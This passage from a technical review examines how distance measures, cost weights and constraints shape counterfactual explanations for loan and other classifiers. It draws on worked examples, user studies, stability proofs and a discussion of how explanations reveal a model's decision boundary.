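Williams and colleagues tested their distance on four data sets by using it in place of the Euclidean distance in several search methods. With the penalty method of Wachter and colleagues, the counterfactuals moved closer to real examples of the requested class in all four. On data about rice grains, for example, the share of the five nearest data points with the requested label rose from 18% to 42%. But on home credit data, the number of unnecessary changes per explanation rose from 1.8 to 6.9. Williams and colleagues attribute this to the data varying enormously in a direction of little use to the classifier, so the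 counterfactual has to move along many minor directions instead. They write that the number of unnecessary changes fell on the other data sets, but their results show a rise from 2.5 to 2.9 on the rice data.

They also asked people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk which explanations they found more satisfying. In a made-up lung cancer example, some respondents cared more about what they would mind changing than about what was typical. One wrote, "i take yellow fingers over anxiety any day."

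### What a weight stands for

The right weights depend on how the applicant wants to use the explanation. If she is checking her file for mistakes, each feature's weight should reflect how likely the bank is to have recorded it wrongly. Wachter and colleagues defend the Manhattan distance on these grounds. If errors in different features are independent and follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, the weighted Manhattan distance is the negative logarithm of their probability, up to a constant. The nearest counterfactual is then the most likely set of errors that would explain the refusal.

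For this purpose, though, each weight should be the inverse of the typical recording error, whereas the MAD measures how much applicants differ from one another. Applicants' incomes may differ by 15 thousand euros and still almost always be recorded correctly.

If the applicant wants to know how to get the loan, the weights should reflect the effort needed to change each feature, and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is a poor guide to that too. Ages vary widely among applicants, so an inverse MAD weight puts only a small penalty on changing age, although nobody can choose to be older. Whoever sets the weights also decides which features an explanation includes and which it leaves out. This is one reason to agree with *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that such explanations are more subjective than they appear.

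The effort a change takes also depends on which features affect others. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, argues that changing a cause takes effort from a person, but the effects that follow do not. Suppose each further year in the job raises the applicant's income by 3 thousand euros. One more year then adds 0.20 to her score directly and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 through her income. She needs only 3.1 more years, which is a distance of 1.56 if only the years count. This is less than the 1.67 for raising income alone, so the nearest counterfactual is now to stay in the job longer.

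The program is still linear, since only the coefficient for years has changed, from 0.20 to 0.32. Beretta likewise finds that the search is no harder than the ordinary one when the causal model is linear and changes simply add to a feature. But the bank can't get the figure of 3 thousand euros from a correlation. Income and years in the job could be correlated only because well-paid people are less likely to leave, and then waiting would not raise the applicant's income.

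### Asking people what a change costs

Few people, if asked directly, could put a number on how hard each feature is to change. Rawal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons*, therefore ask which of two complete recommendations would be easier to carry out. They infer how hard each feature is to change from the answers, using the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise comparisons into scores. The survey does not have to cover every pair of features. *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* also uses pairwise questions, but chooses them one at a time for a single person to narrow down the matrices Ω that fit her answers.

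Knowing how difficult each feature is to change can make the recommended changes much easier. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) presents a method that first estimates these difficulties. The changes it recommends have an average true difficulty of 0.059, compared with 0.30 for an established method that meets the target score almost exactly. This comparison required knowing the true difficulty of changing each feature, which a bank would not know.

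Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, propose to ask before making any recommendation. Each person ranks the features by difficulty, or gives each a difficulty score s, and a formula converts the answer into a weight:

weight = w_min + (w_max − w_min) · ((s − 1) / (s_max − 1))^κ

Here s_max is the person's highest score among the features she can change, and the exponent κ determines how quickly the weight rises. The person does not choose κ, but it can change which explanation she receives, even when her ranking of the features stays the same. Suppose the applicant ranks debt as easiest to change, income next and years in the job as hardest, and the bank multiplies the MAD weights by numbers from 1 to 2. With κ = 2, the multiplier for income is 1.25, and income gains more score per unit of distance than debt (0.48 against 0.40), so the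 explanation is to earn 25 thousand euros more. With κ = ½, the multiplier is 1.71 and income gains only 0.35, so the explanation is to pay off 10 thousand euros of debt.

Budde and colleagues tested several values of κ using simulated answers, because they had no real preference data. They found that personal weights do not keep a person's least preferred features out of the recommendations. A high weight only adds to the penalty for changing a feature, so the feature will still change if that raises the score enough.

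Beretta doubts that any fixed cost function can capture what a change means to a particular person. He instead proposes Feature Space Navigator, an interactive tool that lets the applicant change the features and see how the model's output changes. She doesn't need weights because she can judge for herself whether a change is realistic. But the tool doesn't guarantee that the change she finds is the smallest one that would alter the decision.

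## What each distance does to the explanation: number of changes, stability and disclosure

When a linear model has a single decision boundary and the features have no limits, the nearest counterfactual gives all refused applicants the same mix of changes under the Euclidean distance and has them all change the same feature under the weighted Manhattan distance. Only the amount of change differs between applicants, in proportion to how far their score falls short. Otto and colleagues prove that, for every norm, a direction that leads to the nearest counterfactual for one input does so for all refused inputs.

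A second applicant earns 60 thousand euros, owes 35 thousand and has just started a new job. Her score is 2.4 − 3.5 + 0 − 1.4 = −2.5. She earns twice as much as the first applicant and owes almost three times as much, yet with MAD weights the bank would tell her to earn another 62.5 thousand euros and keep her debt the same. Under the Euclidean distance on the raw numbers, she would need 1.9 thousand euros more income, 4.8 thousand less debt and 9.7 more years in the job. Her changes under both distances are 2.5 times as large as the first applicant's. She would be misled if she read either explanation as an account of what is unusual about her file, because the choice of features depends only on the coefficients and the weights.

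### One large change or several small ones

Wachter and colleagues chose the Manhattan distance for their diabetes experiment because they wanted explanations with few changes, which people can easily check. They trained a neural network to score women's diabetes risk from 0 to 1, using measurements such as age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. They asked what would have to be different for the score to be 0.5. For two of the three women they report, only the insulin level changed, to 154.3 for one and 169.5 for the other. For the third, insulin changed to 160.5 and blood glucose to 158.3.

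With a linear model that has one boundary, the third woman would also have needed only one change. On a curved boundary, the score gained per unit of distance can fall as a feature changes. Once changing a second feature would raise the score just as much per unit of distance, the nearest counterfactual may change both.

Wachter and colleagues did not repeat the diabetes experiment with the Euclidean distance. In their law-school experiment, however, the Euclidean explanations computed on rescaled features changed little besides the exam score. A Euclidean explanation can therefore also look sparse when one rescaled feature has much more influence than the others.

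The bank can also make a Euclidean explanation sparse on purpose. If only some features may change, the projection formula still applies, with the other coefficients set to zero. The distance is the missing score divided by the length of the remaining coefficient vector, so the best features to keep are those with the largest coefficients. For the first applicant, the results are:

| Features that may change | Euclidean distance, raw numbers | Euclidean distance, features divided by MAD |
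|---|---|---|
| All three | 4.40 | 1.21 |
| Best two | 4.47 (debt and years) | 1.39 (income and either of the others) |
| Best one | 5.00 (years) | 1.67 (income) |

On the raw numbers, leaving income unchanged increases the distance by only 1.6%, but the bank must recalculate the other changes. If it only deletes the 780 euros of extra income from the original explanation, the applicant ends up 0.03 points short and the model rejects her again.

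The two distances can differ much more when there are many features. If 100 features have equal coefficients and weights, getting the same effect by changing one feature instead of changing all of them equally makes the Euclidean distance ten times as long. In general, this factor can be as large as the square root of the number of features.

Which explanation is easier to carry out depends on how effort grows with the size of a change. Under the Manhattan distance, the second MAD of a change adds as much as the first. Under the Euclidean distance, changing one feature by two MADs gives a distance of 2, while changing two features by one MAD each gives only 1.41. Virgolin and Fracaros (2022), in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, prefer the Manhattan distance because, for independent features, the effort for each is plausibly proportional to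 its change, and the total is plausibly the sum of these efforts. They add that people can only keep track of a few changes at once. But the last part of a large change is often harder than the first. For example, someone may be able to earn an extra 3 thousand euros a year through overtime but have no way to earn an extra 25 thousand.

### The smallest change and the fewest changes

When the first applicant's income could rise by at most 10 thousand euros, the linear program changed two features, at a distance of 2.17. Changing only one feature would also have been enough, at a distance of 2.5, and an applicant may prefer that.

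Virgolin and Fracaros allow for this by adding a penalty λ for each feature that changes. The total is then 2.17 + 2λ for the two-feature explanation and 2.5 + λ for the one-feature explanation, so the one-feature explanation has the lower total when λ exceeds one third.

No linear program can count changes exactly, because the points that differ from the applicant in at most one feature do not form a convex set. Paying off 10 thousand euros of debt changes one feature, and so does staying five more years, but the point halfway between them changes both. The usual solution is a mixed-integer program, in which a variable z_j is 1 if feature j may change and 0 if it may not:

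minimise Σ_j α_j |δ_j| + λ Σ_j z_j subject to |δ_j| ≤ M_j z_j, each z_j equal to 0 or 1, and the linear constraints

Here M_j is the largest change that feature j could need. If we let z_j take any value between 0 and 1, instead of only 0 or 1, then z_j = |δ_j|/M_j minimises the objective. The penalty for changing a feature becomes an extra weight of λ/M_j on the size of its change, so the program is again a linear program that minimises a weighted Manhattan distance. This is why the Manhattan distance is a good but imperfect substitute for counting changes.

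Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, examine what happens when the number of changed features, called the Hamming distance, is the only measure of distance. They start from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis's account, in which "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in all the closest worlds where A is true. A full explanation must then cover every closest counterfactual. Without the limit on income, the full explanation for the first applicant would be that the bank grants the loan if she earns at least 55 thousand euros, owes at most 2 thousand, or has at least seven years in the job.

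Such an explanation gives her a choice, but finding all the closest points takes a lot of computation and may be infeasible for features with infinitely many values. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore propose a simpler kind, which lists the features to change and the features to keep, and guarantees the new prediction whatever values the other features take. They compute these explanations for tree ensembles and neural networks, using either mixed-integer programs or solvers for logical constraints. The explanations generally require no more changes than those from popular methods that return a single point.

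### What people prefer

Researchers have rarely asked the people who receive explanations which ones they want. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 review by Mark Keane and colleagues in which only 21% of studies included an evaluation with users, and 7% used one to compare different methods.

In a pilot study, Choudhury and colleagues asked 20 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to choose between two counterfactuals for each of 20 refused loan applications. The first was nearer by Manhattan distance with each feature divided by its range. The second was nearer when the researchers also weighted the features by how hard they thought each was to change. People chose the first about 64% of the time, and the sparser of the two about 69% of the time. Both figures are above the 50% that guessing would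 give, though Choudhury and colleagues treat them as a failure of both measures. The 64% figure also comes from comparing two ways of weighting features, so it doesn't measure how often people prefer a near counterfactual to a distant one.

In the first of the main study's two interviews, 41 participants each chose one counterfactual from each of 25 pairs, and the researchers estimated each person's weights from her choices with the Bradley-Terry method of Rawal and Lakkaraju. In the second interview, participants chose the counterfactual that was nearer by their own weights over one that was nearer without weights 80% of the time. People chose rounded and exact values about equally often. The participants came largely from university mailing lists and personal contacts, and they were responding to an imagined refusal.

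Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, also found that methods based on the Bradley-Terry model did best, but only after they added many more comparisons, made by large language models instead of people.

The interviews also revealed a problem with explanations that make the whole change in one feature. The interviewers gradually increased the change in a participant's preferred option until she rejected it, and most features had such a limit. One participant ruled out any rise in income above 20%, because it would mean changing jobs. For the first loan applicant, 20% is 6 thousand euros, but the Manhattan explanation with MAD weights requires a rise of 83%. Choudhury and colleagues therefore propose a model in which people first discard options that exceed one of their limits, then choose the nearest of the rest by their own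 weights. It predicted 27 of 32 choices correctly, but these came from the same interviews that had suggested the model.

Other studies found little connection between distance and approval. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024) studied 362 participants in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*. Choudhury and colleagues report that participants' willingness to accept a suggestion did not correlate with its Manhattan distance or its number of changes.

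Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Each person rated 12 of them for accuracy, clarity, plausibility, detail and overall satisfaction. Across the 85 counterfactuals, neither the number of changes nor the Manhattan distance had a correlation with the average rating stronger than 0.1 in either direction. With so few explanations, the true correlation could still be around 0.3. All the counterfactuals came from one method that looks for nearby points, so people may have seen few distant ones.

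For mushrooms, both measures had moderate to strong negative correlations with several of the ratings, which Liedeker and colleagues interpret as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. For obesity, most correlations were positive, and for heart disease there was no clear pattern. However, Liedeker and colleagues may have misread the signs, because they do not mention reversing the answer scale, which ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no". If they did not reverse it, the negative correlations mean that people preferred more and larger changes.

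When people make their own counterfactuals, they do not look for the smallest change either. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), participants altered handwritten digits that a program had misread. They made larger edits than four automatic methods did, and their results looked more like typical examples of the intended digit. This finding may not apply to loan applications, though, where every extra change takes work.

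None of these studies compared a Manhattan explanation with a Euclidean one, so they give only indirect evidence on whether people prefer one large change or several small ones.

### What people learn

An explanation can also be useful without being popular. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, tested this with an online game in which players feed a pack of aliens and work out which plants make the pack grow. Players who saw counterfactuals for their past choices did better than players who got no explanation.

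In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022), the same researchers used the game to compare two kinds of counterfactual. One group saw the nearest counterfactual to each choice, and the other saw a "plausible" one, which had to be an example from the training data and so was usually further away. In each of 12 rounds, players chose up to six leaves of each of five plants, and they saw the counterfactuals after every second round. The researchers recruited 100 people and analysed data from 74, after excluding those who were careless or too quick.

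Kuhl and colleagues expected the plausible counterfactuals to help more, but the group with the nearest ones had larger packs by the end. The evidence for this comes mainly from the last round. They also report a significant difference in round 11 (p = 0.012). They describe such p-values as corrected for multiple comparisons, but this one matches the uncorrected test (the test statistics for rounds 11 and 12 seem to be swapped in print). Corrected for 12 rounds, it would be about 0.14.

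The groups did not differ significantly in how fast they decided, how well they could name the plants that mattered, or how helpful they found the explanations. The players with the nearest counterfactuals may have done better because a small difference from their own choice was easier to understand. They also knew nothing about alien diets beforehand, so a typical example had no special meaning for them, whereas a loan applicant has a much better idea of what a normal income is.

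### Stability when the data change slightly

Two applicants with almost the same file would expect almost the same explanation. The Euclidean distance guarantees this whenever they request the same prediction and the feasible set is convex. Let x and y be the two applicants' data, and p and q their nearest counterfactuals. Since q is also feasible for the first applicant and p for the second, the optimality conditions give

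(p − x)·(q − p) ≥ 0 and (q − y)·(p − q) ≥ 0

Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

‖q − p‖² ≤ (y − x)·(q − p)

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most ‖y − x‖‖q − p‖, so the counterfactuals are never further apart than the applicants. The same inequality also leads to a stronger result:

‖q − p‖² + ‖(q − y) − (p − x)‖² ≤ ‖y − x‖²

The second term on the left is the squared difference between the two recommended changes, which are what the applicants see. So these changes also cannot differ by more than the applicants do.

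Artelt and colleagues measure stability by adding random noise to a person's data and checking how far the counterfactual moves. For a linear model with d features and independent normal noise of variance 1 in each, they prove that the expected squared Euclidean distance between the old and new counterfactuals is d − 1. They call this a curse of dimensionality because this expected value grows with the number of features.

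The noise has an expected squared length of d. The counterfactual moves slightly less than the person does, because the projection removes the noise perpendicular to the boundary and keeps the noise in the other d − 1 directions. The expected squared difference between the recommended changes is 1, regardless of the number of features.

The same is true of their experiments. They added noise to three data sets and measured the median Manhattan distance between the counterfactuals before and after. They also tested plausible counterfactuals, which have to lie where the training data are dense. For softmax regression, the results were as follows, with the average size of the noise added for comparison:

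| Data set | Average size of the noise | Movement of nearest counterfactual | Movement of plausible counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, 13 features | 10.4 | 10.16 | 1.87 |
| Breast cancer, 30 features | 23.9 | 24.04 | 22.48 |
| Handwritten digits, 64 features | 51.1 | 53.71 | 48.78 |

The nearest counterfactuals moved about as far as the noise had moved the data. The plausible ones moved less for every model and data set, but the difference was large only on the wine data. There, the density requirement probably gave most inputs nearly the same counterfactual. This keeps the counterfactual fixed, but the change needed to reach it still varies with the input.

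Artelt and colleagues regard instability as a form of unfairness because similar people should get similar treatment. They warn that with the Manhattan distance, two people with similar data may get explanations involving entirely different features.

With a linear model and a single boundary, this can happen only if there is a tie. Otherwise, everyone changes the same feature, and the recommended changes differ by no more than the applicants do, measured by weighted Manhattan distance. In a tie, the solver can choose differently for each applicant. With the limit on income, for example, the bank could tell one applicant to pay off 6 thousand euros of debt and tell her colleague, whose file is almost the same, to wait three more years. The bank can prevent this by always breaking ties the same way.

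A fixed rule does not help when the model changes. Suppose the first applicant's income cannot rise at all, and the bank retrains its model every month. The coefficient for debt moves from −0.099 to −0.101, while she remains 1 point short:

| Coefficient for debt | Manhattan distance, MAD weights | Euclidean distance, features divided by MAD |
|---|---|---|
| −0.099 | Job +5 years | Debt −5,000 euros, job +2.53 years |
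| −0.101 | Debt −9,900 euros | Debt −5,000 euros, job +2.48 years |

An applicant who had spent the month following the Manhattan explanation would now get a different recommendation from the bank. Her earlier plan would still work, because five more years would gain the same point as before, but she may not know that.

With either distance, the nearest counterfactual can jump when the requested prediction has several separate regions. For example, if a learning vector quantization model has two "grant" prototypes far apart, two similar applicants near the midpoint between them may have their nearest counterfactuals in different regions.

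Virgolin and Fracaros consider what happens if a person suffers a setback while acting on an explanation. They specified realistic setbacks for the features in five data sets and looked for explanations with few changes. These explanations often failed after a setback, and the person then needed much more effort than expected or could no longer reach the goal. If the first applicant in the loan model raises her income by 25 thousand euros but her debt grows by 2 thousand in the meantime, she is 0.2 points short and needs another 5 thousand euros of income. The same rise in debt would leave her equally short if she followed the Euclidean explanation, since both counterfactuals lie exactly on the boundary.

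They distinguish between setbacks in the features a person is changing and setbacks in those she is supposed to keep as they are. Protecting against the first kind was more reliable and took less computation. This matters for sparse explanations, which leave most features unchanged. For a complicated model, the only general way to check the unchanged features is to try many possible setbacks, because the prediction at one point doesn't guarantee the prediction at another. Checking them is easier for a linear model, because the worst setback in each feature lowers the score by a known amount.

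### What the explanation reveals about the model

A bank that gives out exact Euclidean counterfactuals reveals its decision boundary to the first person who receives one. The change δ is a multiple of the coefficient vector w, so it gives all the coefficients up to a common factor. The counterfactual x' lies on the boundary, so it also gives the constant. The first applicant's change is (0.775, −1.938, 3.876), and multiplying it by her counterfactual gives δ·x' ≈ 27.13. She can therefore write the bank's rule as

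0.775 · income − 1.938 · debt + 3.876 · years ≥ 27.13

Multiplying this by 0.0516 gives the bank's rule, with its coefficients of 0.04, −0.10 and 0.20 and its constant of 1.4. She can predict whom the bank will refuse without knowing this factor. But if the model is a logistic regression, she would need it to work out how quickly the probability of repayment rises with the score.

Otto and colleagues prove that one counterfactual is enough to determine the boundary for any distance whose norm is smooth away from zero. A ball growing around the applicant first touches the boundary at the counterfactual. If the ball's surface is smooth, only one plane can touch it at that point without cutting into it, and that plane is the boundary. The Manhattan distance's ball is an octahedron, which usually touches the boundary at a corner. Planes at many angles can touch a corner without cutting into the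 octahedron, so one counterfactual does not determine which of them is the boundary.

A Manhattan counterfactual still reveals some information about the scoring model. With MAD weights, the first applicant learns that an income of 55 thousand euros would put her on the boundary, and that changing her income raises her score the most per MAD. A thousand euros of debt can therefore affect the score at most 3.75 times as much as a thousand euros of income (the true ratio is 2.5). She also learns that the bank would refuse anyone whose data are at a weighted distance of less than 1.67 from hers.

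To find the whole boundary, an outsider needs more points on it. Otto and colleagues give a procedure that normally takes p + 1 counterfactuals for a model with p features. The first reveals the direction of the change, and the direction helps to choose p further inputs whose counterfactuals are certain to determine the boundary. With suitable inputs, even fewer are enough. Suppose the first applicant compares notes with two others:

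| Income, thousand euros | Debt, thousand euros | Years in the job | Income needed, thousand euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 | 2 | 55 |
| 30 | 11 | 2 | 52.5 |
| 30 | 12 | 3 | 50 |

Reducing debt by 1 thousand euros has the same effect as raising income by 2.5 thousand, and another year in the job has the same effect as raising income by 5 thousand. The rule must therefore be income − 2.5 · debt + 5 · years ≥ 35, which is the bank's rule divided by 0.04.

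Otto and colleagues conclude that the choice of distance significantly affects a model's security. The effect is large for a single curious customer but small for a group. With 20 features, the Manhattan distance raises the number of explanations needed to recover the boundary from 1 to about 21, and a price-comparison website could collect that many in a day. If the outsider knows the size of the safety margin built into the counterfactuals, the margin only doubles the number of queries. Withholding explanations would not keep the boundary secret either. Otto and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Lowd and Meek that an outsider can approximate a linear model from its decisions alone, and that the number of queries grows only slowly as the required accuracy increases.

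The theorem assumes exact numbers and features without limits. If the bank rounds the changes to the nearest thousand euros and the nearest year, the applicant gets only an approximate rule. A feature that reaches its limit no longer changes in proportion to its coefficient. The outsider must also know which distance the bank used. If the bank divides features by their MADs, she must divide each change by the square of its MAD to recover the coefficients.

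The bank may see this disclosure as a drawback, but the applicant can use it to find alternatives. From the Euclidean explanation on the raw numbers, she can work out that either paying off 10 thousand euros of debt or staying five more years in the job would be enough by itself. From the Manhattan explanation, she learns only that earning 25 thousand euros more would be enough.

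## Adding limits, fixed features, categories and plausibility

With MAD weights, the first applicant's nearest counterfactual raises her income from 30 to 55 thousand euros, which few people could manage before applying again. The program allows such changes and even impossible ones, such as a negative debt, but the bank can add constraints to exclude them. If the constraints are linear, the problem remains a linear program under the Manhattan distance and a quadratic program under the Euclidean distance.

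Most everyday limits are linear. Suppose the model also uses the applicant's age, as a fourth feature:

| Requirement | Constraint | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The feature cannot change | δ_j = 0 | She wants the loan now, at her present age: δ₄ = 0 |
| The feature has a range | L_j ≤ x_j + δ_j ≤ U_j | Debt cannot be negative: 12 + δ₂ ≥ 0 |
| The feature changes in one direction | δ_j ≥ 0 | Age cannot fall: δ₄ ≥ 0 |
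| Two features depend on each other | g·x' ≤ h | Debt may not exceed half a year's income: x'₂ − 0.5 x'₁ ≤ 0 |
| Two changes depend on each other | g·δ ≤ h | Every further year in the job makes her a year older: δ₃ − δ₄ ≤ 0 |

Each linear inequality adds one row to the solver's input, and a fixed feature can be dropped from the program's variables. Only linear constraints leave the form of the problem unchanged, although Artelt and Hammer write that quadratic ones do too. A convex quadratic constraint keeps the problem convex but requires a different kind of solver.

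Limits can also leave no counterfactual. Suppose that within a year the applicant can earn at most 3 thousand euros more, pay off at most 5 thousand euros of debt and add one year in her job. Together these changes add 0.12 + 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.82 points, but she needs 1, so the solver will report that the problem is infeasible.

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, treat this as a finding in its own right. It proves that the model gives the applicant no recourse, their term for a person's ability to change a decision by changing features she controls. A gradient search that finds no counterfactual doesn't prove this, because it may have missed one. Recourse also depends on the bank's threshold. If the model is a logistic regression, the applicant's best attainable score of −0.18 corresponds to a probability of about 45.5%, so she has recourse at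 a threshold of 40% but not at 50%.

Such a proof is only as reliable as the limits it assumes. Ustun and colleagues note that when features are unbounded, everyone has recourse under a linear model if they can change at least one feature it uses. They therefore recommend loose limits to avoid false findings of "no recourse". Unrealistic changes then have very large distances.

### The house-price example

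Artelt and Hammer show how much one extra row can change. For a learning vector quantization model of the Ames house prices, they froze five features that describe decks, porches and the pool, and looked for the smallest change that would move an expensive house into the cheaper class. The result had a second floor five times as large as the first, so they added the constraint that the second floor must be no larger than the first. The areas are in square feet:

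| House | Basement | First floor | Second floor | Living area | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1,120 | 468 | 1,588 | Expensive |
| Counterfactual | 0 | 366 | 1,824 | 2,225 | Cheaper |
| Counterfactual with the constraint | 373 | 1,454 | 1,454 | 3,125 | Cheaper |

The constraint makes the two floors equal because, when a new constraint excludes the old optimum of a convex program, the new optimum lies on that constraint's boundary.

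Neither counterfactual is sensible, though. The first enlarges the living area by 40%, and the second nearly doubles it and adds a basement. In the constrained version all four areas grow, yet the model classifies the house as cheaper. The areas are also inconsistent, because the two floors make up the whole living area in the original house but only 2,908 of the 3,125 square feet in the constrained version.

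More rows would help, such as one requiring the living area to equal the sum of the floors and another preventing it from increasing. But each row repairs only a fault that someone has noticed, and the more serious fault here is in the model, which predicts low prices for some very large houses. The program correctly found a nearby house with a low predicted price, and constraints that excluded such houses would hide useful evidence about the model. Russell makes the same point about credit, arguing that an applicant would have grounds to contest a refusal if an explanation showed that a more recent missed payment would have led to approval.

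### A margin against small slips

A counterfactual on the decision boundary fails if the applicant ends up a single euro short. Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, therefore require the prediction to hold at every point within a distance ρ of the counterfactual. Call the difference between the planned and the actual result the slip s. For a linear model the requirement is

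w·(x' + s) + b ≥ 0 for every s with ‖s‖ ≤ ρ

This is an infinite number of constraints, but only the worst slip matters. The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖\*, is the most that a slip of length 1 can change the score, so a slip of length ρ can lower it by at most ρ‖w‖\*. The constraints therefore reduce to one:

w·x' + b ≥ ρ‖w‖\*

The right-hand side is a known number, so the constraint is still linear in x'. The required score simply rises from 0 to ρ‖w‖\*. This holds whichever norm measures the slip, and that norm need not match the distance that measures the change. For the loan model with features divided by their MADs and ρ = 0.1, the extra score is:

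| Slips allowed | Dual norm of w | Extra score |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature by up to ρ at once | Sum of the absolute coefficients | 0.14 |
| Euclidean length up to ρ | Euclidean length of w | 0.082 |
| Manhattan length up to ρ | Largest absolute coefficient | 0.06 |

With the limit on every feature, the applicant must gain 1.14 points, so her income has to rise by 28.5 thousand euros instead of 25 thousand. She can then earn 1,500 euros less than planned, owe 400 euros more and have about ten weeks less in the job, all at once, and still get the loan. Maragno and colleagues favour this kind of limit because it gives a range for each feature. The applicant gets the loan with any income from 57 to 60 thousand euros, combined with any debt from 11.6 to 12.4 thousand and any tenure from 1.8 to 2.2 years.

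The margin does not affect which features change. Otto and colleagues prove that a robust counterfactual lies in the same direction as an ordinary one, only further away.

If the slips in each feature are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, Maragno and colleagues choose ρ so that the whole slip has length at most ρ with a given probability. For three features, the Euclidean norm and a probability of 95%, ρ is 2.80σ. They acknowledge that this is cautious, because many longer slips do no harm. In a linear model, the slip s changes the score by w·s, which is normal with standard deviation σ‖w‖, so an extra score of 1.645σ‖w‖ is enough for 95%, about 41% less than the general rule requires.

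This margin does not protect the applicant against changes in the bank's model. If retraining can move the coefficients by any vector of length up to ρ while b stays the same, the worst case gives

w·x' + b ≥ ρ‖x'‖\*

The norm now applies to the unknown x', so the constraint, though still convex, is no longer linear when the norm is Euclidean. Maragno and colleagues give an example to show that a counterfactual can stay valid under every slip of size ρ and still become invalid after a small change in the model. Their arithmetic contains a sign error, and the point they chose stays valid after the change. Their conclusion still holds, because a point more than twice as far along the first axis would become invalid.

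### Categories

Some features are categories rather than numbers. Suppose the bank's model also uses the type of employment contract, which may be temporary, permanent or self-employed. The usual method, one-hot encoding, replaces this feature with three variables, one for each type. The variable for the applicant's type is 1 and the others are 0. Each variable has its own coefficient, say 0 for temporary, 1.4 for permanent and 0.5 for self-employed.

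If the program treats these variables as ordinary numbers, it can return nonsense, such as an applicant who is permanent and self-employed at once. Two conditions prevent this:

d_temp + d_perm + d_self = 1

each d equal to 0 or 1

The first is an ordinary linear constraint. The second, which rules out fractions, turns the problem into a mixed-integer program. It is necessary because rounding a fractional solution can miss the nearest counterfactual. For example, the first applicant has a temporary contract and needs 1 point. Suppose a switch to a permanent contract counts as a distance of 2. The switch gains 0.7 points per unit of distance, compared with 0.6 for income, so if fractions were allowed, the linear program would return 71% of a permanent contract, at a distance of 1.43. Rounding this up to a full contract gets her the loan at a distance of 2, but raising her income alone gets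 it at 1.67.

Russell handles a harder case, where a feature can be either a number or a code. In FICO's home credit data, the months since a person's last delinquency (a missed payment) can be a number or one of three codes. The code −7 means "condition not met", which includes having no delinquencies, and −8 and −9 mark different kinds of missing record. So −7 and −8 are different categories, and the gap between them can't be treated like the small gap between 7 and 8 months.

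His solution is a set of constraints that he calls the mixed polytope. Let c be the numerical part, with a range from L to U, and let F be a fixed value within that range that c takes when a code applies. The variable d_num is 1 if the feature is a number, and each d_k is 1 if code k applies:

d_num + Σ_k d_k = 1

c = F − l + u

0 ≤ l ≤ (F − L) · d_num

0 ≤ u ≤ (U − F) · d_num

If d_num is 1, then l and u can move c anywhere from L to U. If d_num is 0, both must be zero, so c stays at F and exactly one code applies. (Russell prints L − F instead of F − L. This is a misprint, since the bound would then be negative whenever F is above L, and the feature could never be a number.)

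These constraints nearly make the 0-or-1 condition unnecessary, because minimising a linear function over the mixed polytope gives whole values for the d variables even when the program allows fractions. But the constraint on the prediction cuts through the polytope and creates new corners with fractional values, like the 71% of a contract, so the condition is still needed.

### What the mixed polytope found

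The encoding turned the 23 features of the FICO data into 56 variables. Russell did not compare his method with the penalty method on these data, because the penalty method would have needed a separate run for every combination of codes, about four million in all. In the law-school data, he encoded race the same way as other features, as a number fixed at 0 plus a code for 1, so a single program replaced the two runs that Wachter and colleagues had needed.

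The first explanations for each person were usually short. One person with a "bad" rating learned that their file lacked an external risk estimate and that a value of 72 would have been enough for a "good" rating. Two people with similar files received similar explanations. Both first explanations removed the last delinquency and lengthened the time since the last credit inquiry, from 0 to 24 months for one person and from 0 to 20 for the other. The second person also needed one more change of code.

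These explanations are coherent only in that each feature has a permitted value. Several change the last delinquency to −7 for people who had missed a payment one, three or nine months earlier. That helps someone whose record is wrong, but nobody can undo a real missed payment. Setting d_k = 0 for that code would rule this out.

Ustun and colleagues give every feature that can change a list of permitted values, with a 0-or-1 variable for each value. The penalty for each value comes from a table, so it can depend on the change in any way. They measure it in percentiles, so the penalty for a rise in income depends on the share of people whose incomes fall between the old and new amounts. In their credit experiments, the solver took less than 0.1 seconds to find the best change or prove that none existed.

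### Branch-and-bound

Solvers handle the 0-or-1 conditions with branch-and-bound. In the contract example, the solver first allows fractions and gets 71% of a permanent contract at a distance of 1.43. The 0-or-1 conditions only remove options, so no valid counterfactual can be nearer than 1.43. The solver then splits the problem in two. With d_perm = 0, the nearest counterfactual is 25 thousand euros more income, at a distance of 1.67. With d_perm = 1, it is the permanent contract, at a distance of 2. Both meet the 0-or-1 conditions, so the search ends and the solver returns the income increase, which is the nearer of the two.

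Larger problems need more splits, but the solver can discard a branch as soon as its lower bound is no better than the best valid counterfactual so far, which often avoids most of the computation. Maragno, Röber and Birbil (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations Using Optimization With Constraint Learning*, offer the user the valid counterfactuals that the solver finds along the way as alternatives. This takes no extra computation, but it gives no control over how different the alternatives are from one another.

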